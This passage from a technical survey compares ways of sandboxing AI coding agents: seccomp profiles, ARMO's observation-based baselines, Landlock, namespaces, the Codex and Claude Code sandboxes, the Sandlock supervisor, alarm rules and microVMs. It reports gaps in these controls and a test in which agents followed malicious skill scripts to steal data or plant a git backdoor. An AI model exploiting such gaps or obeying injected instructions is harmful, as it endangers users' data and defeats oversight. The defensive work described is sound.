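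Kang and colleagues compared BEACON with Confine on 71 images and 45 known kernel flaws. On average, BEACON's profiles protected about 85 to 87 percent of the containers from a given flaw, against about 60 percent for Confine. Some of this advantage comes from removing unneeded *capabilities*, the separate permissions into which Linux divides an administrator's powers, rather than from shorter lists of system calls. Several of the flaws require the capability to send raw network packets, and BEACON removed it from 70 of the 71 containers. Neither system protected any container against a flaw in the *write* system call, because the containers needed that call.

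Like Wan and colleagues, Kang and colleagues left out general-purpose containers. Kang and colleagues consider it "not feasible" to narrow the system calls of images that contain only an operating system or a language such as Python, because customers normally add their own application before using them. These systems therefore get their best results on software with a known job. The results also measure how well the kernel is protected, but an attacker who has taken over an agent may want only the files and keys that the agent can already read.

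### Tests written by language models

Observation works better with more varied tests, and language models can write tests with little effort. Two posters from 2026 apply this to containers. In *Hybrid Seccomp Profiling with LLM Assistance for Container Security*, Ahn, Kim and colleagues gave a model the official documentation of five server programs, along with user questions from the programming site Stack Overflow. The model generated 114,718 test programs for the database PostgreSQL alone. In *AI-assisted sandboxing container policy generation*, Vo and Liljestrand, from a Huawei laboratory in Helsinki, used a similar method with far fewer tests. Their model extracted 16 PostgreSQL functions from the documentation and turned them into 102 scenarios and 439 tests. The scenarios included errors, simultaneous requests and large amounts of data.

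The table compares how many system calls each method allowed. The figures for Confine come from Ahn and colleagues, who ran it on the same programs as their own system.

| Program | Wan and colleagues, ordinary tests | Ahn and colleagues, generated tests | Vo and Liljestrand, generated tests | Confine, code analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PostgreSQL | 99 | 93 | 155 | 249 |
| Elasticsearch | – | – | 138 | – |
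| Memcached | – | 48 | 63 | 150 |
| Redis | 74 | 70 | – | 148 |
| Nginx | 76 | 76 | – | 170 |
| Apache | 73 | 65 | – | 151 |

The lists from Wan and colleagues and from Ahn and colleagues are similar in length, although they were made nine years apart using very different tests. This suggests that the number of calls a server needs is fairly stable, but two lists of 76 calls could still contain different calls. The two posters differ much more on PostgreSQL. Under the shorter profile, the kernel would refuse at least 62 of the calls that Vo and Liljestrand recorded. Their traces include container start-up, which may explain part of the difference.

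The generated tests also revealed calls that code analysis had missed. For PostgreSQL, Memcached, Redis and Apache, Confine's long lists each lacked two calls that the tests triggered, and for Nginx one. According to Ahn and colleagues, such omissions made services fail or stop. They describe the problem with three sets: *S*, the calls found by analysis; *D*, the calls observed in tests; and *G*, the calls the program really needs. Nobody knows *G*, but they expect its size to lie between those of the other two:

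```
|D| ≤ |G| ≤ |S ∪ D|
```

They allow everything in either *S* or *D* because they consider an interrupted service worse than a slightly longer list. They plan to count the calls that only the analysis found and raise an alarm if a program makes them too often.

Vo and Liljestrand also tested their profiles against patterns taken from known attacks. The profiles blocked 24 of 25 patterns for PostgreSQL, 24 of 25 for the search engine Elasticsearch, and all 20 for Memcached, which keeps frequently used data in memory. As with BEACON, these results include the effect of removing capabilities. When a container makes a high-risk call or an unusual sequence of calls, their system compares those calls with the behaviour recorded in the tests. If there is no match, a language model assesses the event and can suggest a change to the profile.

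### ARMO's proposal for agents

A model can derive tests for a database from its manual, but no manual lists everything people will ask a coding agent to do. The main proposal for extending the method to agents therefore relies on observing what they do. It comes from ARMO, which sells Kubernetes security software and would profit if customers adopted the approach.

In *AI Agent Sandboxing & Progressive Enforcement*, Hirschberg (2026), ARMO's chief technology officer, argues that agents should be observed because they are unpredictable. He writes that security teams suffer from "policy paralysis" because they do not know what their agents normally do. If they guess and make the rules too tight, agents fail, developers complain, and the team loosens the rules again. An attacker who takes over an agent through prompt injection may then reach databases the agent never needed if the rules are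 too loose. Many teams write no rules at all, which Hirschberg believes is the most common situation.

The article describes four stages. Many organizations are at the first, where the security team may not know which agents are running, so the work begins with an inventory. The team then observes each agent without blocking anything, and records its tools, network connections, processes and files. Next, it enforces limits on the riskiest agents. An agent that contacted only two network destinations in two weeks, for example, is then limited to those two. For other agents, the software only reports deviations. In the last stage, every agent has enforced limits, and new agents start with observation.

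Hirschberg says most teams have usable profiles after 7 to 14 days and suggests a 30-day schedule, with one week for the inventory and one for observation before any enforcement. A customer support chatbot should need less time than an agent that analyzes different data every day. Hirschberg advises starting enforcement with the "most stable, highest-risk agents" while continuing to observe the others. This fits the experience with fixed programs, where the method worked best on software with a narrow job. It also means a coding agent, whose users may ask for almost anything, would be among the last to get an enforced profile.

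ARMO's software uses eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small checking programs inside the kernel. According to Hirschberg, it can limit network destinations and file paths, which a seccomp filter cannot read. ARMO says the software uses 1 to 2.5 percent of processor time and 1 percent of memory. This finer control requires more detailed observation. Two runs that use the same system calls may contact different servers, so a list of servers takes longer to complete than a list of calls. Hirschberg writes that nobody can write a network policy for an agent whose destinations depend on the questions people ask it. A policy built from the past two weeks' destinations has the same problem, because it fails when somebody asks a new kind of question.

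Four weeks later, ARMO published a much more skeptical article about behavioral baselines, which are records of what is normal for a program. Ben Naim (2026), in *Detecting Intent Drift in AI Agents With Runtime Behavioral Data*, states that they "structurally fail for AI agents in Kubernetes". Kubernetes runs containers in units called pods and constantly replaces them, for example when demand changes or a new version comes out. The security tool Kubescape needs 24 hours by default to learn what is normal, so a profile tied to a pod that lives for, say, four hours would never be finished.

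ARMO attaches the profile to the *Deployment*, the Kubernetes object that creates and replaces a group of identical pods. A new pod then starts with the profile built from earlier ones. This solves the problem of short lifetimes, but not the other causes of failure that Ben Naim names, such as changing prompts, models and tools. For these, the article recommends looking for suspicious sequences of actions, such as reading an unfamiliar table of customer data and then sending data to an unknown server. Such a system mainly detects attacks, whereas an allowlist blocks everything unfamiliar in advance.

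By May, ARMO had lengthened the observation period. Hirschberg (2026), in *Runtime-Derived Least Privilege for AI Agents*, gives two to four weeks as typical and warns that a shorter period will miss legitimate variation. When a customer changes the model or the tools, the software is supposed to recognize the change as legitimate and adjust the profile during its next observation cycle. None of the three articles reports how often a finished profile blocked something an agent legitimately needed, which Wan and colleagues measured for web servers and databases. The May article also describes the profile differently, as a boundary "around a shape, not around an enumerated set of allowed actions". A seccomp allowlist is such a set, so ARMO's later proposal still begins with observation, as the older method does, but no longer relies on a fixed list.

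## The case for fixed kernel rules with some decisions made at run time

A rule that stops generated code from writing outside the project directory needs no trial period, because it does not depend on which programs the agent starts. The engineers behind several sandboxes for coding agents use rules of this kind: they decide in advance what must never happen, have the kernel prevent it, and allow everything else. An agent can then use curl in one run and Python in the next without anyone revising a profile. But some rules are hard to settle in advance. An agent may need the network to install packages and have no good reason to use it afterwards, and a fixed rule can only allow network access for the whole run or block it for the whole run.

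### How Landlock, namespaces and seccomp divide the work

A seccomp filter cannot read file names or network addresses, so developers leave files and the network to other parts of the kernel. Landlock, available since Linux 5.13, lets any process restrict its own access without administrative rights. Salaün (2026) describes three steps in *Landlock*. The process first names the kinds of action it wants to control, such as reading files, writing files or connecting to a TCP port, and the kernel will refuse all of these by default. It then adds rules that permit some of them on one port or in one directory and everything below it. Finally, it applies the ruleset to itself, which restricts the process and all its later children until they exit. They can add more rulesets, up to a limit of 16, and the kernel then permits an action only if every ruleset does.

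For the build example, the harness could fork a child process that creates a Landlock ruleset allowing reads in the system directories and writes in the project and /tmp, where the compiler keeps intermediate files. The child then applies the ruleset and loads bash. All nine processes run normally. If build.py tries to open the user's access keys, the kernel blocks it, as it would block curl, git or a program the model had just written. Landlock also avoids the race that makes it unsafe for seccomp filters to check file names, because the kernel applies the rule to the file it actually opens.

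Landlock's network rules contain port numbers but no addresses, so permission to use port 443 covers every HTTPS site. Landlock does not restrict files that a process opened before applying the ruleset, and child processes inherit those open files. According to Salaün, it also cannot yet restrict some file operations, including changing a file's owner or permissions.

Namespaces close some of these gaps. A process tree can have its own mount namespace, where the whole file system is mounted read-only and the project is mounted on top as a writable directory. A read-only mount also blocks the changes to file ownership and permissions that Landlock does not block. A program in a network namespace without a connection cannot reach the internet directly, whatever system calls it makes. A small program called bubblewrap, or bwrap, sets up such namespaces for ordinary users.

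Once other mechanisms control access to files and the network, seccomp only has to block the system calls they do not cover, and a short denylist is enough for this. A supervisor, an ordinary program outside the sandbox, can make the few decisions that have to wait until run time.

| Question | Mechanism | Possible rule for the build example |
|---|---|---|
| Which files can the processes read or change? | Landlock or a mount namespace | Write only to the project and /tmp |
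| Can they reach the network? | Network namespace, or Landlock for ports | No direct connection |
| Which other kernel features can they use? | Seccomp denylist | No sockets for the kernel's cryptographic functions |
| Does this connection suit the current step? | Supervisor | Package registry only, and only until the tests start |

### The sandboxes in Codex and Claude Code

Codex runs generated commands in a sandbox by default. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the commands have no network access and can write only to the workspace, meaning the current directory and temporary directories such as /tmp. On Linux, Codex enforces this with bubblewrap and seccomp. The developers' notes, *linux sandbox*, describe how bubblewrap mounts the whole file system read-only, adds the writable directories on top, and then makes a few directories inside them read-only again, including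 .git and .codex. Codex also sets *no_new_privs* and installs a seccomp filter to block network access.

Codex's Linux sandbox changed because some directories inside a writable project have to be made read-only again. *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (Willison, 2025) reported that in November 2025 Codex on Linux still used Landlock for files and seccomp for the network. A Landlock ruleset permits access if any rule along the path permits it. If a rule makes the project writable, .git inside it becomes writable too, and the only way around this is to list everything else in the project separately. Mounts avoid this problem because they can nest. Codex's developers made bubblewrap, which uses mounts, the default on 11 March 2026, according to the change log in *linux sandbox* (2026). Landlock remains as a fallback, but according to the notes in *linux sandbox*, only for policies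 that the older design can express.

Claude Code has a similar sandbox, but it is off by default. Anthropic describes it as a boundary around shell commands and the processes they start. Other parts of Claude Code, including its tools for reading and editing files, run outside it. On Linux, the sandbox uses bubblewrap and lets commands read almost all files on the computer and write to the working directory and a temporary directory. It uses seccomp only for a filter that blocks Unix sockets, which programs use to communicate within one machine, and it can start without that filter.

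Both products protect certain files inside the writable area because other programs will later run them or read settings from them. A git hook, for example, is a script that git runs automatically. If generated code could write one, the user's next git command might run it without a sandbox. Claude Code therefore refuses changes to git's hooks and configuration, shell startup files and its own settings, while Codex makes the whole .git directory read-only. Codex's rule is simpler, but it interferes with commands such as *git commit*, which need to write to that directory.

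Claude Code runs commands in a network namespace with no connection and runs a proxy outside it. If the model adds *git fetch* to the build, git reads the proxy's address from its environment and sends the proxy its request for the code-hosting site. The proxy checks the site's name against a list of allowed domains, which starts empty. If the name isn't listed, Claude Code prompts the user or refuses the connection, depending on the settings. This lets the sandbox allow one code-hosting site and no others, which the seccomp profile for the same build could not do. Programs that ignore the proxy settings, such as plain ssh and most database drivers, cannot connect even to an allowed site. In Codex, *git fetch* fails unless the user turns on network access, and the user can then add a proxy with its own list of domains.

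Limiting network access to a list of allowed domains leaves gaps. Claude Code's proxy does not normally decrypt traffic, so it relies on the domain name that the program gives it. Anthropic warns that code in the sandbox may be able to use this to reach hosts that are not on the list, and that allowing a broad domain such as github.com can open a path for stolen data.

The sandbox can also be absent when the user expects it. If bubblewrap is missing or Ubuntu's security settings block it, Claude Code by default runs commands without a sandbox. Claude Code can also retry a failed command outside the sandbox, subject to the user's permission settings. Administrators can turn off both behaviors. Codex has a similar problem inside Docker containers whose settings block new namespaces. In that case, OpenAI advises users to turn off Codex's sandbox and rely on the container for isolation.

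### Sandlock

In May 2026, Cong Wang and Yusheng Zheng presented Sandlock, a sandbox written in Rust that combines Landlock and seccomp with a supervisor and needs neither administrative rights nor namespaces. In *Sandlock*, they argue that a policy fixed in advance is not enough because agent behavior is "generated, not known in advance". Someone has to write the policy before the model chooses a command, but whether the command is safe can depend on its arguments, on the address behind a server's name, or on what the agent did one step earlier. No allowlist could contain all those values beforehand. The harness often has information that the policy's author lacked, such as which tool the model asked for and whether the current step needs to start a program.

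This argument counts against a handwritten list as much as against one recorded during a trial, but it applies only to some decisions. A ban on generated code reading the user's private keys, for example, can be set without waiting for the model's next command. Wang and Zheng therefore split the policy, following the rule "use the earliest enforcement point that can decide a policy soundly".

If a restriction can be set before the command starts, Sandlock turns it into a Landlock or seccomp rule, which the kernel enforces alone. These rules cover readable and writable directories, permitted ports and forbidden system calls. If a restriction depends on a value that exists only when the process makes the call, Sandlock sends that type of call to the supervisor. If neither the kernel nor the supervisor can enforce a restriction without leaving a gap for an attacker, Sandlock refuses the operation.

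Some limits on network access can be fixed kernel rules, while others need decisions at run time. Landlock can enforce a rule that specifies only TCP ports, but a rule that names a server needs the supervisor. Sandlock looks up the server's address once at the start and compares later connections with it, which prevents an attacker from changing the address behind an approved name during the run. Sandlock also sends all UDP traffic to the supervisor, because Landlock did not cover UDP when Wang and Zheng wrote. Landlock has since gained rules for UDP ports, so the kernel could now do part of that work.

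Sandlock confines each command in a fixed order:

```
parent   forks
child    applies the Landlock ruleset
child    installs the seccomp filter
parent   attaches the supervisor and signals that it is ready
child    loads the command with execve
```

The child waits for the parent's signal before taking the last step. Until then it runs only Sandlock's own code, so generated code never runs without the full set of restrictions.

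Sandlock needs Linux 6.12 or later and will not start on an older kernel. But for applications in general, Salaün recommends using whatever Landlock features the kernel has and continuing without the others. That makes sense for a program whose developers trust it and want extra protection in case it has a bug. A user running code that nobody has read may prefer an error to a weaker sandbox.

### Handing a system call to the supervisor

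Sandlock's run-time decisions use the notify result of a seccomp filter, a mechanism described in the Linux manual page *seccomp_unotify(2)*. When a process installs the filter, it obtains a file descriptor for notifications and passes it to the supervisor. If a later system call triggers a notification, the kernel suspends the calling thread before running the call. The supervisor receives the call's number, its arguments and an identifier for the request. Unlike a filter, the supervisor can also follow pointers by opening the suspended process's memory, so it can read the file name or network address stored there.

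The supervisor can then either provide a result itself, in which case the kernel never runs the original call, or tell the kernel to run the call as usual.

Telling the kernel to continue is unsafe when the decision depends on data passed by pointer. Suppose a program calls *connect* with the address of the package registry. The supervisor reads the address, finds it on its list and tells the kernel to continue. The kernel then reads the address from the program's memory again, but another thread in the program may have replaced it with the address of an attacker's server. Seccomp filters avoid this race by not following pointers, but a supervisor that follows them is exposed to it. The manual page therefore states that the mechanism "must not be used to make security policy decisions about the system call". A supervisor should let a call continue only if another part of the kernel would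 block a harmful version of it.

Sandlock avoids the race by making the connection on the child's behalf. The supervisor copies the address into its own memory and checks the copy. It then duplicates the child's socket descriptor with the *pidfd_getfd* system call and connects the duplicate using the copied address. Both descriptors refer to the same socket, so the child gets a working connection even though its own call never ran. Another thread can still overwrite the original address, but the kernel no longer reads it.

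The supervisor must also check that it is reading the right memory. The suspended process may have exited, and Linux may have given its process ID to another process. Or a signal may have interrupted the call, and the program may have reused the memory. Sandlock therefore checks with the kernel before and after each read that the original request is still waiting.

This method does not work for *execve*, because a process has to replace its own program. If Sandlock needs to inspect a command's arguments, it first stops every other thread and process that shares the child's memory, and refuses the call if it cannot stop them all. It then reads the arguments and lets the kernel continue. Sandlock leaves decisions about file access to Landlock and does not pass file names to the code that makes run-time decisions.

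### Withdrawing network access before the tests

The main example in *Sandlock* is a project that uses npm, the JavaScript package manager. During installation, npm needs to contact the package registry and write to the node_modules directory. The tests that follow run code from the downloaded packages and should no longer have either permission. If one command performs both steps, fixed rules will either block the installation or give the tests permissions they should not have.

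The harness can give Sandlock a function that runs at selected system calls. Suppose the project uses the test program *jest*. A function that withdraws the network could look like this in Python:

```
def on_event(event, ctx):
    if event.syscall == "execve" and event.argv_contains("jest"):
        ctx.restrict_network([])
    return 0
```

At first, the policy allows connections to the registry. When npm connects, the supervisor finds the registry's address on its list and makes the connection. npm downloads the packages and may start their installation scripts, and the function allows each of these calls by returning 0. When npm then starts jest, the supervisor holds the execve call, so jest doesn't load until the function has replaced the list of permitted addresses with an empty one. If a package tries to contact a server during the tests, even the registry, the supervisor refuses.

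The name "jest" is the weak point of this rule. A hostile package could run its code during installation, or start a copy of jest under another name, and the function would not withdraw anything. Wang and Zheng acknowledge that matching program names cannot confine hostile code. They treat the arguments as a sign that the work has entered a new phase and rely on the other rules to confine the code. In this example, a package that avoided the trigger could still connect to nothing except the registry.

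OpenAI divides the phases more simply in the cloud version of Codex. A setup phase installs dependencies with network access, and the agent then works offline unless the user has enabled internet access. Generated code cannot prolong the setup phase by disguising a program. But an offline agent that needs another package partway through a task cannot download it.

Claude Code has a mode that can change the limits for each command. The model attaches a list of hosts to a command, and a separate model reviews the two together. If the second model approves, only that command can reach the hosts, and only while it runs. This suits an agent that installs packages with one command and runs the tests with the next. If the agent combines both steps in a single command, the tests can reach the same hosts as the installation, and giving each step its own limits would require a function like Sandlock's.

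### Startup time and throughput

Startup time matters because an agent may start dozens of short-lived commands in a minute, and a delay of several hundred milliseconds each time would be noticeable. Wang and Zheng tested Sandlock by running *echo*, which only prints its arguments, 20 times on one workstation with a six-core AMD Ryzen 5 5500U processor, 8 gigabytes of memory and Linux 6.18. The median time with Sandlock was about 6 milliseconds, including about 5 that Sandlock added. Docker took roughly 44 times as long.

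They also measured the throughput of the database Redis, using the median of five runs with 100,000 requests each. Redis completed about 75,200 write requests per second under Sandlock and 75,500 without it, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. Under Docker, Redis reached about 76 percent of its unconfined throughput.

The Redis test used Sandlock's default fixed rules, so it shows that the kernel's part of the work adds little overhead, but it is little help in judging the supervisor's overhead. In a separate test, Wang and Zheng sent small messages back and forth between two confined programs, with the supervisor handling each message. The median round trip rose from 20 to 55 microseconds. This increase is negligible for a request to a language model, which takes at least a tenth of a second.

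File operations could add up to a longer delay, because Sandlock can also have the supervisor capture everything a command writes so that the user can keep or discard the changes at the end. Wang and Zheng give no timings for a build in this mode. As a rough estimate, if opening a file takes the same extra 35 microseconds as a message, this would add about 22 milliseconds to the median session and about 0.27 seconds to one at the 99th percentile, based on the file counts that King and colleagues recorded for Claude Code.

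Wang and Zheng tested the rules with ten cases, such as reading a forbidden file and connecting to an unlisted server, and Sandlock gave the intended result in all ten. Python, make, Node and the test program pytest ran without changes once they had access to their temporary directories. These checks cover ordinary behavior, and none of the ten cases involved a skilled attacker trying to defeat the supervisor.

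### Prohibitions as alarms

Monitoring software can use the same idea by raising an alarm when a process does something forbidden, without a model of normal behavior. Hernández and Lo Prete of Sysdig summarize their approach as "define what should not happen, and detect when it does". Their rules cover four events:

- someone installs an agent on a machine;
- a program unrelated to the agent opens the directory where the agent keeps its access tokens and settings;
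- an agent reads a sensitive file;
- someone starts an agent with an option that turns off its safety controls.

The same rules apply however an attack began. A hidden instruction in a source file and a malicious tool server may both lead an agent to read the same private key, and one rule detects either attack. Recognizing the agent is harder, because Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Codex run in three different ways, and one of them appears to the kernel as the ordinary Node interpreter. Sysdig reports no detection or false-alarm rate for its rules. It has not abandoned behavioral profiles, which Hernández and Lo Prete call promising but still difficult.

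Bühler and colleagues measured how well fixed rules work. The rules in their monitoring system, AgentSpy, prohibit four classes of action: reading credentials, changing files outside the workspace, running untrusted programs or gaining privileges, and contacting unapproved hosts. AgentSpy checks each rule against a single system call, so it can raise an alarm without a record of earlier runs.

The test of AgentSpy's rules used skills, which are folders of instructions and scripts that an agent consults for a particular kind of task. Five skills contained a malicious script, each for a different category of attack: stealing data, destroying data, disrupting a service, installing malware and creating a backdoor. The agent ran each task five times with an instruction to run the script and five times without it. It carried out the attack in 18 of the 25 runs that had the instruction. AgentSpy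 detected 14 of these attacks, missing only four backdoor attacks, and raised no false alarms in the 50 runs.

It missed all four backdoor attacks. In these, the script added an attacker's server to the project's git configuration, so that the agent or the user might later send code there. This broke no rule, because the file was inside the workspace and the script did not contact any server. Bühler and colleagues had not listed this danger, but the default Codex sandbox would have blocked the change because it makes .git read-only, and so would Claude Code's sandbox with its protection for git's configuration.

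The absence of false alarms is encouraging, but there were only 32 runs without an attack. Even if those runs were independent, a false-alarm rate of up to about 9 percent would be consistent with this result. The runs also came from only five tasks, and work that involves unusual hosts or files outside the project might trigger more alarms. An alarm is also weaker protection than a sandbox, because the agent may already have sent the data by the time someone responds. Bühler and colleagues also suggest using their system to test a skill in a microVM before anyone relies on it.

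### Unforeseen actions, the supervisor and the shared kernel

As the missed backdoor shows, whoever writes a prohibition has to foresee the danger. A seccomp denylist, for example, needs an update for each dangerous new interface, such as io_uring. This is less of a problem for files and the network, where the sandboxes permit a few directories and hosts and refuse all others, so nobody has to list every dangerous file. The result is an allowlist of the resources a task needs, which changes far less between runs than a list of programs would.

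Generated code can still delete the project or insert a flaw into its source code without breaking any of these rules, because both actions take place within the permitted area. Sandlock's option to discard captured changes helps with deletion if the user notices in time. An inserted flaw can go unnoticed, and no rule about directories will prevent it.

The supervisor is another concern, because it runs outside the sandbox and handles data from code that may be hostile. Landlock restricts the child but not its parent. When the supervisor makes a connection for the child, its own check may be the only one, and a mistake can give the child access that the kernel would otherwise have refused. Wang and Zheng assume that the supervisor and the harness are trustworthy. Their program has about 7,000 lines, short enough to review, but they report no independent audit. A crash is less dangerous than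 a wrong decision because, according to *seccomp_unotify(2)*, the calls that the supervisor should have handled fail with an error if it exits.

Hernández and Lo Prete object more broadly to sandboxes that come with an agent, arguing that a manipulated agent may disable protections that its own code enforces. This is only partly true of the sandboxes in Codex and Claude Code. Once a command is running, the kernel enforces the limits, and nothing the model generates can remove them. But the harness decides whether the next command gets a sandbox, based on settings and requests from the model. The protected settings files and the option to forbid retries outside the sandbox exist for this reason.

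The hardest objection to answer is that generated code still uses the host's kernel. Landlock, namespaces and seccomp are all parts of that kernel, so a flaw that a permitted system call can reach may defeat all three at once. Namespaces can also make more of the kernel reachable, because a process that creates a user namespace receives every administrative capability inside it and can then reach kernel code that ordinary users normally cannot. By default, Claude Code stops sandboxed commands from creating user namespaces. Ubuntu restricts them for ordinary programs, which is why bubblewrap sometimes fails there. Sandlock avoids this problem by using no namespaces, but Wang and Zheng exclude kernel flaws from the attacks it should withstand. For hostile code from many customers on one machine, they write that "a microVM remains the right answer". OpenAI's *Sandbox security*, which advises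 companies that run their own agent workloads, also recommends isolated computing environments such as virtual machines.

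## The case for keeping generated code away from the host's kernel

Landlock, namespaces and seccomp all depend on the host's kernel, so some engineers conclude that code nobody has read should not make system calls to that kernel at all. They can put another kernel in between to handle the code's system calls. Or they can give the agent no shell and no general-purpose interpreter, so that its code can do only what a much smaller program allows.

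### Opening a file in a container, in gVisor and in a microVM

In the build example, Python opens build.py with the system call *openat*. The call is the same wherever Python runs, but the program that handles it differs.

In an ordinary container, the host's kernel handles system calls. When a program tries to open a file, the kernel runs the seccomp filter, which allows the call, then looks up the name in the container's mount namespace and opens the file. Docker's default profile allows about 300 system calls, and shayon.dev's *Let's discuss sandbox isolation* (2026) puts the kernel at tens of millions of lines of C. An attacker needs only one serious flaw in the code that handles those calls, and may then reach every container on the machine because they all rely on the same code.

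gVisor, which Google developed, adds a second kernel called the Sentry. The Sentry is an ordinary program, written in Go, that implements about 200 Linux system calls. When Python calls openat, gVisor intercepts the call, by default with seccomp's trap result, and the Sentry handles it. If the Sentry needs a file from the host, it asks a helper process, the Gofer, to provide it. The Sentry itself makes only about 70 kinds of system call to the host. An attacker therefore has to take over the Sentry first and then find a second flaw that those 70 calls can reach. Go prevents many of the memory errors that make C programs exploitable, but researchers have found vulnerabilities in the Sentry too.

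A microVM has its own complete Linux kernel, called the guest kernel. The best-known program for starting microVMs is Firecracker, which Amazon built to run large numbers of short programs for its cloud customers. Python's openat call goes to the guest kernel, which finds the file in its own file system. If the contents are not yet in the VM's memory, the guest kernel requests a block from its virtual disk by number, so the host never receives the file's name. The processor then switches to KVM, the part of the host's kernel that runs virtual machines, and KVM passes the request to the Firecracker process, which reads the block from a disk image.

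| Where Python runs | What handles openat | What an attacker must defeat to reach the host |
|---|---|---|
| Container | The host's kernel | The host's kernel, through about 300 calls |
| gVisor | The Sentry, with the Gofer | The Sentry, then the host's kernel through about 70 calls |
| Firecracker | The guest kernel | The guest kernel, then Firecracker's virtual devices, KVM or the processor's own virtualization |

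A VM's guest kernel can allow every system call because the boundary that protects the host lies below it. However many processes the agent starts, the VM reaches the host only through the same few virtual devices, so nobody has to predict the process tree. Generated code can run as administrator inside the VM and install whatever it needs. *Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026), a sandbox that gives each agent job its own Firecracker VM, deliberately does not police the processes inside the VM.

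This design still uses seccomp on the host, where the Firecracker process runs under its own filter. A short allowlist suits that process because it is a fixed program, while the unpredictable programs run inside the VM.

### Hosted agents, Kubernetes and laptops

Companies that run agents for many customers on shared machines have widely adopted microVMs. *Tide* (Wu, Liao and Gu, 2026) describes them as the sandbox of choice on hosted platforms such as Amazon's AgentCore and E2B, which rents out sandboxes for agents. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) reports that Vercel's sandbox also uses Firecracker microVMs. Amazon was using Firecracker for Lambda, its service for running customers' functions, before companies adopted it for agents.

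Kubernetes has a project for the same purpose, Agent Sandbox, launched in 2025. *What Is AI Agent Sandboxing?* (Rozen, 2026) describes its parts. A *Sandbox* is a single pod with a stable identity and persistent storage. A *SandboxTemplate* is a reusable description of one, and a *SandboxClaim* lets an agent framework request one without managing its setup. Operators can also keep a pool of pods ready, which cuts the wait from minutes to seconds. Agent Sandbox creates, pauses and removes these pods, but they normally share the host's kernel. To give a pod its own kernel, the operator has to run it with gVisor or with Kata Containers, which puts each pod in a small VM.

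On developers' own computers, the sandboxes built into Codex and Claude Code share the host's kernel, and many people use no sandbox. Prasakis surveyed 80 people, of whom 68 used coding agents, and fewer than 40 percent of those users ran their agents in a sandbox. He recruited respondents through his professional network, a startup community and a university course, and treats the result as anecdotal. He also compared 22 sandboxes and found that 12, including one from Docker, give the agent a separate kernel. But he was looking for products similar to his own microVM sandbox, so his list probably overstates how common separate kernels are.

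shayon.dev considers a shared kernel acceptable on a laptop, where the likely danger is a careless agent that reads the wrong files, not one that attacks the kernel. This is reasonable for an agent that makes mistakes. It is less convincing for one that has read an attacker's instructions, since the attacker can choose what the generated code attacks.

### What a separate kernel costs

*Nanvix* (2026), which presents a design for running very short programs in the cloud, gives one of the more direct comparisons of isolation methods. One test measured how long a tiny web server took to answer a request once it was running. A second replayed a minute of traffic from Huawei's cloud, starting a new sandbox for every request, to find the highest rate the machine could sustain.

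| Method | Median time to answer | Highest rate with a new sandbox per request |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary process | 121 microseconds | 4,310 per second |
| Firecracker, booted each time | 240 microseconds | 43.1 per second |
| Firecracker, restored from a snapshot | – | 43.1 per second |
| gVisor | 387 microseconds | 8.62 per second |

Once the server is running, the differences are a fraction of a millisecond, which no agent's user would notice. Starting sandboxes adds far more overhead. Firecracker VMs started at a hundredth of the rate of ordinary processes. A single gVisor sandbox started much faster than a freshly booted Firecracker VM, but under load gVisor sustained only a fifth of Firecracker's start rate.

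A snapshot is a saved copy of a running machine's memory and state, and restoring it avoids the boot. VMs restored from snapshots in this test took roughly 40 to 70 milliseconds to start, judging by the comparison with Nanvix's own VMs, which took 7. Snapshots also reduced peak memory from 2,211 to 382 megabytes. The maximum rate stayed the same because the VMs were competing for other resources on the host. The test is harsh because no sandbox served more than one request.

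Loading the software an agent needs can take much longer than starting a kernel. In *Readie*, Sivaraman, Li and colleagues (2026) timed a container that needed the Python packages pandas, PyTorch and NLTK. With nothing stored on the machine, the container took 17.4 seconds to become ready, including 15.0 seconds to download and unpack the packages. In a large image already on disk, importing just one of the packages took 2.7 to 7.3 seconds. Restoring a snapshot made after the import took 0.29 to 0.42 seconds. All these sandboxes were containers, so none of the delay came from a guest kernel.

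A bigger snapshot contains more packages but takes longer to restore. Sivaraman and colleagues estimate the startup time in seconds as

```
T = 0.32 + 0.0031 × M + R
```

where *M* is the memory in megabytes taken up by the packages in the snapshot, and *R* is the time needed to import any packages it lacks. A 32-megabyte snapshot with NumPy, pandas, scikit-learn and Matplotlib takes about 0.42 seconds. If the script also needs XGBoost, which takes 0.7 seconds to import, the total is about 1.12. Their system, Readie, keeps a set of small snapshots and picks the one with the lowest estimate for each script. It started sandboxes 3 to 22 times as fast as existing methods with the same storage.

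gVisor also slows programs down while they run. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes agents in healthcare, puts the cost at 2 to 5 milliseconds for each new network connection and 20 to 40 percent for reading files in sequence. Rozen gives 5 to 15 percent for programs that make many system calls. An agent that waits half a second or more for each reply from the model will hardly be affected, but a large build reads thousands of files. Compatibility can be a bigger problem, because a program may depend on a system call, or a detail of one, that the Sentry does not reproduce. A microVM runs real Linux and mostly avoids this.

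Firecracker needs access to the processor's virtualization features, which many cloud customers lack or get only in a slower form because their server is itself a virtual machine. *ParaCell* (Wu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier measurements in which running one VM inside another increased startup time by 114 percent and cut the throughput of programs with heavy input and output by a factor of up to 4.3. gVisor can run without the virtualization features. Firecracker also cannot give a VM direct access to a graphics processor, so an agent that trains models would need a different program, such as Cloud Hypervisor.

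### One sandbox for the whole session

*Sandlock* makes the cost argument against this approach in terms of a single command, since the overhead of a container or microVM can be out of proportion to a Python call that takes 50 milliseconds. The argument is strong if every command gets a new VM and weak if one VM lasts for the whole session. Suppose a session has 30 commands. Sivaraman and colleagues measured a fixed cost of 0.32 seconds for restoring a sandbox, and a command in one of Ghosh's running VMs took 0.06 seconds in a test. The two figures come from different systems, but they give a rough idea of the difference:

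```
new sandbox for each command:     30 × 0.32         = 9.6 s
one sandbox for the session:      0.32 + 30 × 0.06  = 2.1 s
```

Even the larger figure may be small compared with the time the model takes. In *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* (2026), agents worked on a range of tasks in ordinary Docker containers, and running code took about 2 percent of the total time with each of two models. Doubling the time spent running code would make a session about 2 percent longer. An agent that compiles large programs would spend a bigger share of its time running code.

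The stronger reason to keep one sandbox is that commands depend on each other. *TideSand* (2026) notes that agents' sandboxes keep files, processes and memory for the whole task because later actions build on earlier ones. An agent may start a test server with one command and send it a request with the next. If the second command ran in a new VM, the server would not be there. *TenonAgent* (2026) sets three conditions for safely removing a sandbox between commands: every process from the last command has ended, later commands don't need an open connection or a live interpreter session, and all the files that matter are in directories that outlast the sandbox. If a command leaves a server running that the task needs, TenonAgent keeps the sandbox.

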